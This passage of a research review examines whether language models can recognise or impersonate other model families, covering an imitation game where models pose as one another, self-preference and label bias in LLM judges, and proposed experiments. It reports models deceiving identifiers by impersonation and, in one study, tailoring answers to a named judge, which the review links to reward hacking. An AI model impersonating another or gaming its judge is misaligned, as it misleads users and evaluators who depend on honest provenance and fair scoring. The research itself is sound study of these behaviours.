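The experiment can't show how much the missing names affected identification, because the identifiers were never given a version with names. It also didn't test false names.

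### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to compare hidden, true and false names with a language model as the identifier, though some come close. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, researchers told models they were a rival model, but measured how this affected the models' attitudes to the two names. Mitropolsky and colleagues told partners to behave like the identifier's own model, which changes how the partners write as well as their claimed identity. In *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026), a service uses the model it advertises for the first four turns and then switches to another, but trained classifiers have to detect the switch.

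A good experiment would have to separate two effects of a false name. It might change how the target writes, and it might change what the identifier believes. Researchers could separate them by varying what they tell the target and what they show the identifier:

| What the target is told | Text shown with no name | Text shown with the true name | Text shown with a false name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about its name | Baseline | Value of a true name | Effect of a false name on the identifier |
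| Not to give its name | Effect of the ban on the writing | Value of a true name after a ban | Effect of a false name after a ban |
| To use a false name | Effect of the new name on the writing | Whether a true name corrects the answer | Both effects together |

The researchers would first delete any names from the texts, then add the chosen name in a standard line at the top. The targets should come from small labs as well as large ones, and each false name should appear equally often. Otherwise, an identifier that always answers "GPT" would seem to be misled by false claims to be GPT and unaffected by all other false claims.

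The main result would be how far a false name pulls the identifier towards it:

pull = P(answers "Claude" | text labelled "Claude") − P(answers "Claude" | same text, no label)

Here all the texts come from other families. Subtracting the second term corrects for the identifier's tendency to answer "Claude" regardless of which family wrote the text. With 400 texts in each cell, the margin of error for a single accuracy near 50% would be about 5 percentage points.

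Researchers should also run a trained classifier on the same texts, without names, to measure how much the instructions changed the writing. They should ask the identifiers for a probability for each family, to check whether the identifiers weigh the name and the style sensibly. If so, a false name should barely affect Claude Fable 5.2's answers for GPT, Claude and Gemini texts, which it recognises almost every time. It should affect Fable's answers much more for MiniMax and Zhipu texts, whose style Fable rarely recognises.

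## Can one model pass itself off as another?

Giving a model a false name barely changes how it writes, but a prompt can also tell it to imitate the style of the model it claims to be. Mitropolsky and colleagues tested such imitation in May 2026 by having nine models play a guessing game called the Generalized Turing Test. Imitation often worked, and GPT-5.4 convinced the other models that it was a copy of them about 91% of the time. But some models accepted almost any partner as a copy of themselves, while the best identifier, Gemini 3.1 Pro, rejected at least 62% of its imitators.

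### The game and its scores

In Alan Turing's original imitation game, a machine tries to convince a human judge that it is human. In the generalized version, any model B can take the human's place, and one instance of B acts as the identifier. Its partner is equally likely to be a second instance of B or another model, A, instructed to imitate B. The identifier can ask anything for up to 40 turns, then answers 1 if it judges its partner to be the same model as itself and 0 if not.

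The probability that the identifier is right is an average over the two kinds of partner:

*p*(A, B) = ½ P(B accepts a copy of itself) + ½ P(B rejects A's imitation)

Its advantage over guessing is *d*(A, B) = *p*(A, B) − ½. If *d* is at most a small margin ε, A passes the test against B. The paper's notation for this is A ≥ B.

Each model gets a score for each role. The fooling score is the share of a model's imitations that the other models accept. The distinguishing score is the model's average *p* when it is the identifier. The mean of the two is the Turing score, which is also the model's chance of winning against a random opponent in a random role.

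GPT-5.4 shows how this works. It accepted a copy of itself in only 7 of 39 games, or 18%, and it rejected about 95% of Gemini's imitations. For Gemini imitating GPT-5.4, therefore,

*p* = ½ × 0.18 + ½ × 0.95 ≈ 0.565

and *d* is about 0.065. Averaged over all eight imitators, *p* was 0.550, which is GPT-5.4's distinguishing score. Its fooling score was 0.907, so its Turing score was about 0.73.

The nine models were Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2, Mistral Large, Ministral 8B, Qwen3 32B and Grok 4.20. Across 2,160 trials, Gemini's distinguishing score was 0.810 and Claude Opus's was 0.772, both far above GPT-5.4's.

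### Strict and lenient identifiers

GPT-5.4 is a weak identifier mostly because it answers "different" by default. It rejected 82% of its own copies and, judging by its distinguishing score, about 92% of imitators. A model that always answers "different" scores exactly 0.5, because it rejects every copy as well as every imitator. Always answering "same" also scores 0.5. In the yes-or-no test by Bai and colleagues, the older GPT-5 also denied authorship almost every time.

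GPT-5.4 rarely answered "same", but those answers may still have been informative, because it accepted 18% of copies and only about 8% of imitators. With equal numbers of each, a "same" answer would be right about 69% of the time. This estimate is rough because, with 39 games, the true acceptance rate for copies could be from 9% to 33%.

The scores don't show why GPT-5.4 rejected its own copies. The researchers seem to have told the copies, like the impostors, to imitate the identifier's model, and a copy trying to act like itself might exaggerate. GPT-5.4 could also have rejected a copy for naming a version it didn't expect, since models often get their own name wrong and the researchers didn't tell the identifier in its prompt which model it was.

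Gemini and Claude Opus could not have reached their scores by defaulting to one answer. Gemini's distinguishing score of 0.810 is the average of the rates at which it accepted its copies and rejected its imitators. Neither rate can exceed 100%, so each must be at least 62%. For Claude Opus, both rates were at least 54%.

The fooling score is easier to distort because it depends on who the identifiers are. Every model except GPT-5.4 had to try to fool GPT-5.4, which rejected nearly everyone. Suppose that another model was just as good an imitator and fooled the seven other identifiers 90.7% of the time, but GPT-5.4 only 5% of the time. Its fooling score would be

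(7 × 0.907 + 0.05) / 8 ≈ 0.80

So GPT-5.4 could lead an equally good imitator by about 11 percentage points just because it never had to fool itself as the identifier. Any model that is a strict identifier gets some of this benefit when it imitates. A fairer comparison would have every model try to fool the same identifiers.

### More turns

In another set of games, Mitropolsky and colleagues fixed the number of turns in advance, from one to eight. Claude Opus caught Gemini imitating Claude 40% of the time after one turn and 90% of the time after three or more. Gemini caught Claude imitating Gemini 20% of the time after one turn and 70% to 80% of the time by three to five turns. Ministral 8B, a small model, almost never caught Gemini, regardless of the number of turns.

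These figures cover only the games with an imitator. An identifier that became more likely to reject any partner as the conversation went on would show the same rise without getting better at telling copies from imitators. To rule this out, the researchers would also need to report how often Claude accepted a real copy after one turn, three turns and so on.

The samples are also small. Each setting had ten games, so the rise from 40% to 90% means four games became nine. If the number of turns made no difference, a gap this large could happen by chance about one time in 17. The rate stayed at about 90% for longer games, though, so chance is not a very likely explanation.

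Claude did worse in the ordinary games, where it could choose when to stop within a limit of 40 turns, than in the fixed-length games. It caught Gemini in 22 of 40 ordinary games, or 55%. This result is harder to explain. Claude may have stopped asking questions too early, but the prompts also differed. In the fixed-length games, the identifier knew exactly how many rounds it had and could not answer before the last one.

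### Meeting the real model first

An imitator can only copy what it knows, so in a variant with querying, it first talks to a "specimen", a fresh instance of the model it has to imitate, for up to 20 turns. The identifier never sees this conversation. This variant is more realistic for most commercial models, because anyone who wants to imitate Claude can talk to Claude first.

In theory, a specimen should never hurt the imitator, which can ignore it. Mitropolsky and colleagues prove a version of this. If an imitator A passes the ordinary test with margin ε₁, and does no worse with a specimen at least a fraction 1 − ε₂ of the time, then A passes the test with querying, with a margin of at most ε₁ + ½ε₂.

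The reverse isn't true, and their proof is simple. A model's copies could all store the same password and identify each other by asking for it. An imitator that has already talked to one of the copies can get the password by asking and then repeat it, but without that contact it will fail, however capable it is.

Seeing answers from the real model could help an imitation a great deal or harm it. Gemini passed as Claude in every game where it had first asked a real Claude at least one question. Claude's imitation of Gemini worked best after five questions, but there were so few games that this peak could easily be noise.

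Mitropolsky and colleagues read ten transcripts from pairs of models for which querying had made the imitation worse. The imitator sometimes reduced what it had learned to a checklist or a slogan, then played a caricature. A published transcript from outside the games with a specimen shows what a caricature can look like. Gemini, imitating Grok, was asked for its favourite thing about being an AI, and it joked about taxes, "truth-seeking sarcasm" and raising the answer to life from 42 to 420. Real Grok models may joke like this at times, but a model that puts all of a family's best-known habits into one reply is probably an imitator.

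### When style is off limits

To find out what the identifiers relied on, Mitropolsky and colleagues repeated some games but told the identifier to ask substantive questions and not to use clues about identity or surface style. Claude Opus then caught Gemini in only 1 of 25 games, compared with 22 of 40 before.

The drop from 55% to 4% is far too large to be chance, and it is strong evidence that Claude had been relying on style and identity. The drop makes sense because Gemini can solve most of the mathematics and logic problems that Claude can, so a correct answer is equally likely from either. Substantive questions should work better against a weak model imitating a strong one. Mitropolsky and colleagues report that the broad relationships between models held up under the new instructions, so Claude's games against Gemini may be an extreme case.

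Without the ban, identifiers asked about identity, style and similar traits most often at the start of a game. Such questions made up 51.9% of first-turn questions, compared with 41.8% of questions overall.

### Recognising a third party

Recognising a copy of oneself is a special case. The Universal Turing Test is the version closest to identifying a stranger, since the identifier, the imitator and the imitated model can all be different. The identifier is told a model's name and has to say whether its partner is that model or an imitator, which is still easier than an open-answer test.

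Mitropolsky and colleagues used four identifiers and five models, with ten games for each combination. The five models all came from different families, so an identifier that confused two of them had also confused two families. Averaging the published scores gives the share of imitators that each identifier accepted when it was not itself one of the two models involved:

| Identifier | Imitators accepted |
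|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 90% |
| Qwen3 32B | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1% |

Gemini's 1% may reflect a bias towards answering "imitation", which Mitropolsky and colleagues note it seemed to have. An identifier that gives that answer nearly every time will catch nearly every imitator, even if it can't tell imitators from the real model. DeepSeek and Qwen had the opposite bias, and neither could rank the models consistently.

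Claude was the best of the four. For some pairs of models its advantage was around 0.3, so it was right about 80% of the time. Always giving the same answer would produce an advantage of zero. The next table shows Claude's decisions in more detail. Its last column roughly estimates what the results would be if every imitator had imitated the same mix of models. This estimate assumes that an imitator's skill and the difficulty of the model it imitates have additive effects.

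| Model | Accepted by Claude when imitating others | Others accepted by Claude when imitating it | First column, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 66% | 12% | 57% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49% | 20% | 41% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34% | 75% | 45% |
| Qwen3 32B | 23% | 66% | 29% |

The middle column varies the most. Claude rejected most models that pretended to be GPT or Gemini, and accepted most that pretended to be DeepSeek or Qwen. This fits the later finding that the best identifiers recognize the style of the large labs' models much better than that of other models. If Claude is only vaguely familiar with DeepSeek's style, it has little reason to reject a bad imitation. But Claude could also have tended to reject any model that claimed to be a famous one, in which case it would have rejected many real GPT and Gemini models too.

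The first column probably overstates how much better the stronger models are at imitation, because the models had different targets. GPT-5.4 was the hardest model to imitate and never had to imitate itself, while DeepSeek and Qwen had to imitate both GPT and Gemini. After the adjustment, GPT-5.4 is still the best imitator and Qwen the worst, but the gap between them shrinks from 42 points to 27, and Gemini no longer beats DeepSeek. Each figure in the first column is based on about 30 games, so differences of 10 points or so mean little.

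### Performing Claude

In the paper's main example, Gemini 3.1 Pro imitated Claude in a game where Claude Opus 4.6 had to decide whether it was talking to a copy of itself. During the game, Claude asked its partner to complete a sentence, and Gemini's reply mentioned Dostoevsky and the smell of ozone. Gemini also said that it tried to avoid false depth.

Claude then asked whether its partner was performing "Claude-ness" more than usual because it knew about the test. Gemini admitted that it was. It said that the line about ozone and Dostoevsky had been very stylised, the kind of false depth it claimed to avoid, and that Claude had caught it "playing the tragic AI".

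Claude called this impressive and said it would expect such honest self-criticism from a Claude model. It added that it was becoming more suspicious because its partner fitted the idea of Claude so well. It then wrongly answered 1, "same model".

Claude mistakenly treated a typical answer as strong evidence. Self-criticism may be common in Claude's replies, but a good imitator of Claude will produce it too. Claude made the problem worse by revealing to Gemini, in its question, which quality it was looking for. Claude had no better grounds for its growing suspicion, because a real copy of Claude would also have fitted well.

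Habits that the imitator doesn't know about, such as Claude's arbitrary choices, would be better evidence, although an imitator with access to a sample of Claude's output could learn some of them in advance.

In another transcript, the roles were reversed. Claude was imitating Gemini, and Gemini asked whether its partner might really be an Anthropic model with a prompt telling it to identify as Gemini. Claude said it would not keep denying it. When Gemini asked for a haiku about its true identity, Claude wrote one that ended with "Claude beneath the veil".

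Before Claude confessed, Gemini had correctly identified Claude's developer, citing its partner's habit of reflecting on itself. This is a case of a language model identifying its partner's model family in conversation despite deliberate imitation, but it is a single example that the researchers picked because it was interesting. It also shows that an imitator with a convincing style can still fail because it stops lying. A fooling score therefore measures a model's willingness to deceive as well as its skill.

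Imitation can mislead trained classifiers too. In *Forging LLM Authorship Fingerprints with Targeted Rewriting*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether rewritten summaries could pass for those of a chosen model family. With ordinary prompting, they passed about a third of the time at best. With a model trained for the purpose, they passed 61% of the time. Claude was the hardest family to imitate.

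### Is a good imitator a more capable model?

Mitropolsky and colleagues are interested in imitation mainly as a way to compare models' general ability. Mitropolsky first made the argument in a March 2026 blog post, *What is Intelligence?*. If model B can't tell model A's output from its own, then A can do everything B can, at least as far as B can judge, so A must be at least as intelligent as B. Such a test also wouldn't go out of date the way a fixed set of questions does, because models would get better at questioning and imitating one another as they learned about the test.

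The paper claims only that the test might be an additional way to compare models. Its evidence is that the Turing scores broadly agree with three public rankings, with the leading labs' models near the top of each.

That agreement is not very informative, because the nine models range from Ministral 8B to Claude Opus 4.6, and almost any sensible measure would put the largest models above the smallest. The scoring also favors stricter identifiers, and GPT-5.4, Gemini and Claude Opus all seem to have been fairly strict. A harder test would be whether the scores correctly rank models of similar strength.

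GPT-5.4 is the clearest problem for the capability explanation, because it was one of the strongest models in the test yet distinguished little better than chance. Its successor, GPT-6.1 Sol, has a similar gap. It is poor at naming the lab behind a text but among the best at labelling human and AI work. Desai and colleagues found that this second ability rises closely with general capability (a correlation of 0.94 across 61 models).

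The argument in the blog post also depends heavily on what B asks. Claude mostly caught Gemini through style and identity, so when Gemini got past Claude, it showed that it could talk like Claude, but not that it could write the same software or prove the same theorems. In the password example, a very weak model with a password would reject every imitator that had never met it, including far more capable ones. Mitropolsky and colleagues use the example to justify letting imitators meet a specimen, but it also shows that a model can fail to imitate another without being less intelligent.

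A ranking has one more requirement. If A passes against B, and B passes against C, then A should pass against C. Mitropolsky and colleagues prove that this holds under certain conditions, the most unusual of which is that B, when it is the identifier, sometimes tells its partner to imitate C and then questions it as C would. If A could not do this as well as B, the request would expose it. The resulting margin is

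ε = α/ζ + β + γ + δ

where α and β are the margins in the first two tests, ζ is the probability that B makes this request, and γ and δ allow for imperfect imitation. If α is 0.02 and B makes the request in one game out of ten, the first term alone is 0.2, which would let A pass even if C identified it correctly 70% of the time. None of the models in the experiment behaved this way, so the theorem can't be used to rank them.

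All nine models date from spring 2026 or earlier, and the leading labs have since replaced theirs with stronger ones. A newer model might have more information about other models' habits, which would help with both identification and imitation, so it is hard to guess which of the two the change favours. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 recognised text from the three large labs' models almost perfectly, but none of the text it read came from a model imitating another.

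## Do models act on a family they have inferred?

Language models often change their behaviour when a researcher tells them which model they are dealing with. There is much less evidence that they work out a partner's family unprompted and then act on it, and no published experiment appears to have tested both steps together.

### Telling a model its partner's name

After their identification tests, Choi and colleagues ran three case studies in which they gave a model its partner's name. In the first, a "sender" model helped a "solver" with competition mathematics. The sender restated each problem and explained how to solve it without giving the answer. The solver read only this explanation and had to reply with only a final answer. The sender's prompt either named the solver or called it "another agent".

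Naming the solver raised the accuracy of weak solvers, such as Mistral 7B and Llama 3.3, by up to 10%. It made almost no difference for strong solvers, or when Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the sender. The gains were more noticeable when a model wrote for itself or for a model from its own family, as when o4-mini wrote for GPT-4o-mini.

These gains don't show that senders adapt spontaneously, because both versions of the prompt asked for an explanation suited to the solver's "capabilities and characteristics". Some of the gain may also have come from the sender solving more of the problem itself. o4-mini's explanations for Mistral were more detailed and, as Choi and colleagues note, implicitly revealed the answer. A test with wrong names would help explain the gains. If calling Mistral "DeepSeek R1" raised its accuracy just as much, the senders would be responding to the presence of a name rather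 than using information about Mistral.

In the second case study, a model answered 100 questions twice, once with the judge's name in its prompt and once with an anonymous judge. The judge compared the two answers. In most pairings, the answer written for the named judge won more often. Choi and colleagues see this as a sign of reward hacking, in which a model pursues a high score at the expense of what the score is meant to measure. DeepSeek was an exception when it judged itself, with a win-lose ratio of 0.63.

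That exception may not mean that knowing the judge did harm. The main text describes the ratio as wins divided by losses, but the formula in the appendix divides wins by all other results, including ties. That formula would give 0.64 for 39 wins, 39 losses and 22 ties, even though knowing the judge would have made no difference. If Choi and colleagues used this formula, their ratios above 1 understate the advantage of knowing the judge.

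In the third case study, on safety, knowing the other model's name had no significant overall effect, though models that adapted more to named judges tended to gain more from knowing the name (moderate correlation, r = 0.394).

In the mathematics and judging studies, the model never saw anything its partner had written, so it could not have inferred the name on its own.

### When a label is the only clue

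A much weaker cue than a full prompt about its partner can also change a model's answers. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) tested 12 Llama, Gemma and Qwen models on multiple-choice questions that each model had already answered correctly on its own. The model saw each question again with scripted answers from seven "participants", who all gave the same wrong letter. No other model took part.

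One sentence in the prompt stated the model's group, and a label beside each answer gave that participant's group. In one version, the groups were the model's own family and GPT. In another, they had the arbitrary names "Group Blue" and "Group Green". The table shows how often the models switched to the wrong answer.

| Who gave the wrong answer | Answering at once | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
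| Participants with no group | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| The model's own family | 16.4% | 8.1% |
| GPT models | 6.9% | 4.7% |
| The model's own colour | 16.4% | 8.0% |
| The other colour | 4.2% | 4.8% |

A majority from the model's own family raised the rate by 3.1 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, while a GPT majority lowered it by a significant 6.4 points. The arbitrary colours had a larger effect than the real difference in architecture, but only because the models resisted the other colour so strongly; the increase for their own group was the same in both versions. When the models reasoned first, the family labels no longer had a significant effect, while the colours still had a small one.

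If a meaningless colour works at least as well as a family name, the models may be reacting to whether a label matches their own, and not to anything they know about GPT. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because GPT was always the other family. It does show that the label can matter more than the answer. When one of the seven participants was labelled "GPT" and gave the correct answer, the models followed a wrong majority from their own family even more often, 21.6% of the time.

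A label can also outweigh the style of a text. Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each write ten blog posts and then vote for the best post on each subject. Claude chose its own post 46.7% of the time without labels, 60% with true labels, and 18.5% when its posts carried Gemini's name. Gemini's votes for itself fell from 45.3% without labels to 11.3% with true labels. The exact figures are unreliable because there were only 30 posts, but changes this large are hard to explain by anything except the names.

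The direction of such effects can depend on the prompt. In *The AI in the Mirror* (2025), Long and Teplica had models play a game in which each player repeatedly decides how many of ten points to put into a shared pot. Some prompts falsely described the opponent as the same model. When models were instructed to be selfish, this claim made Llama 4 Maverick contribute about 2.0 points more per round and Qwen3 2.6 more, according to the paper's table (its text says they contributed less). After Long and Teplica reworded the prompts, stopped repeating the rules and stopped asking for reasons, the same claim made Llama contribute 0.5 points less and Qwen3 0.6 less.

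### Reactions to unnamed text

Telling a model its partner's name removes the hard part of the task, which is inferring the family from the partner's text. To show that a model acts on an inferred family, researchers would have to give it only that text, not ask about authorship, and find that its behaviour depends on the family it infers.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, come closest at the level of families. Judges from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families compared pairs of unnamed answers, and no judge read its own. To measure favouritism towards family *f*, Awuni and colleagues compared different judges' support for the same answers:

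lift(*f*) = support for *f* from *f*'s judge − average support for *f* from the other judges

Qwen's answers, for example, got 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other judges, a lift of 7.6 points. All four families had a positive lift, from 3.4 to 8.4 points. The more obvious method, comparing how one judge treats its own family and other families, doesn't separate favouritism from quality. It would have given Qwen, the strongest family, a bias of 16 points and Yi, the weakest, almost none.

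So judges do treat unnamed text from their own family differently, but they could do this without any idea of who wrote it. Each token (a word or word piece) in a same-family answer was, on average, about twice as probable to the judge as one in another family's answer. When Awuni and colleagues adjusted for this familiarity, the estimated family effect shrank by 61%. G. and Lindsey found a possible mechanism for such reactions. Models carry an internal signal of how surprising the latest token was, and this signal affects how confident their next predictions are. A judge that favours unsurprising text will favour its own family's answers even if it cannot tell who wrote them. The remaining 39% might come from recognition, or from preferences that models in a family share for other reasons.

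Judges' uncertainty may also explain much of their apparent favouritism. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) studied cases where a judge preferred its own wrong answer to a correct one. When they swapped in another model's wrong answer to the same question, judges often preferred that too. This tendency accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference on average. On one set of reading questions, Llama 4 Scout favoured its own wrong answers 35% of the time, only 6.5 percentage points more often than it favoured other models' wrong answers.

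*Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* comes closest to testing the whole chain for a model's own text. Replacing two words of a judge's answer with synonyms made the judge worse at recognising the answer and less likely to prefer it when it was wrong. The same edits had less effect on judges that had written neither answer, so a drop in the answer's quality can't be the main reason. The results fit the idea that recognition causes the preference. But a synonym also makes a text less predictable to the model that wrote it, so familiarity could explain the results equally well.

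*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared labelled and unlabelled work, using ten recent models. Each model picked 20 story elements from the same list of 200, so the judges saw choices rather than prose. A simple classifier identified which model had made a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Yet without labels, the judges showed no preference for their own selections after Chae and colleagues controlled for quality and excluded two judges whose scores barely varied. The labels "your own selection" and "another language model" produced a gap of 0.43 points on a seven-point scale, regardless of which model had made the selection.

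In that experiment, the judges acted on authorship only when a label stated it. The clues may have been too faint for them, and Chae and colleagues say the effect of stylistic clues is still untested. The labels also distinguished only self from other, so even a positive result would not have shown that a judge had inferred a particular family.

### The comparison needed

Choi and colleagues' mathematics study could be adapted to test the full chain. The sender would first read a few ordinary messages from the solver, on subjects unrelated to mathematics, and would then write its explanation under one of three conditions:

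| Condition | Solver's messages | Solver's name |
|---|---|---|
| Name told | Rewritten by a third model to remove the style | Given |
| Style only | Original | Not given |
| Neither | Rewritten | Not given |

The prompt should not mention the solver's identity or ask the sender to adapt. The messages should reveal nothing about the solver's ability, since a sender that notices a mistake can simplify its explanation without knowing the solver's family.

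Even if the solver did better with "style only" than with "neither", the sender might be reacting to the style itself. To check, an experimenter could ask the sender afterwards, in a separate conversation, who wrote the messages. Kimi K2 would be a useful solver because Claude Fable 5.2 attributes some of its texts to the right lab and others to different labs. If Fable's explanations for Kimi K2 varied with its guess, and resembled those it writes for a solver with the guessed name, this would be good evidence that it acts on the family it has inferred.

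The expected effect is easy to estimate roughly. Suppose that a correct guess helps as much as a told name and a wrong guess has no effect. Then

gain from style = *u* × *a* × gain from name

where *u* is how often the sender forms a guess unprompted and uses it, and *a* is how often that guess is right. Take a gain of 10 percentage points from a told name. The identifiers of 2025 were right about other families 9% of the time, so the gain from style would have been at most 0.9 points, far too small for a test with 100 problems to detect. For Fable and the three large labs, *a* is close to 1, so the experiment would mainly measure *u*, which nobody knows. Detecting a gain of 5 points reliably would take about 1,600 problems per condition if accuracy is near 50% and each condition uses different problems.

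### Should models be harder to tell apart?

Choi and colleagues end by asking whether models should keep their individual characteristics or become more standardised, so that other models can't identify them. The main argument for standardising them is that anonymous evaluations may stop being anonymous as identification methods improve. If familiarity causes much of the favouritism, making models write more alike could also reduce it.

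The evidence that this would work is mixed. In a second experiment in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, each judge paraphrased the competing answer so that both answers were in the judge's own style. The judges then recognised their own answers more often and favoured their own wrong answers more, although the paraphrasing should have removed the bias. They seem to have chosen the answer they agreed with. Removing differences of opinion between models as well would defeat the purpose of asking several of them.

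Hiding labels takes much less work, and it can have a large effect. In *When Identity Skews Debate*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) studied debates in which each model saw its own previous answer and another participant's. When the two disagreed, Qwen2.5 32B adopted the other answer far more often than it kept its own, a gap of 0.608. Without labels showing which answer was whose, the gap was 0.024. However, all the participants were copies of one model, so differences in family style could not reveal who wrote each answer. A debate between models from different families would be a harder test of whether hiding labels works.

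Where style might still influence a judge, another option is to use judges from several families. Awuni and colleagues found that changing the mix of judges altered 18.5% of outcomes compared with a balanced panel. Both measures are a better first step than standardisation because they leave the models unchanged.

Distinctive outputs also have uses. A sender that recognised a weak solver could give it more help, if the gains seen when senders are told a solver's name also occur when they infer it. Parikh could discover that a host was apparently serving Gemma under Llama's name only because models differ in their arbitrary choices.
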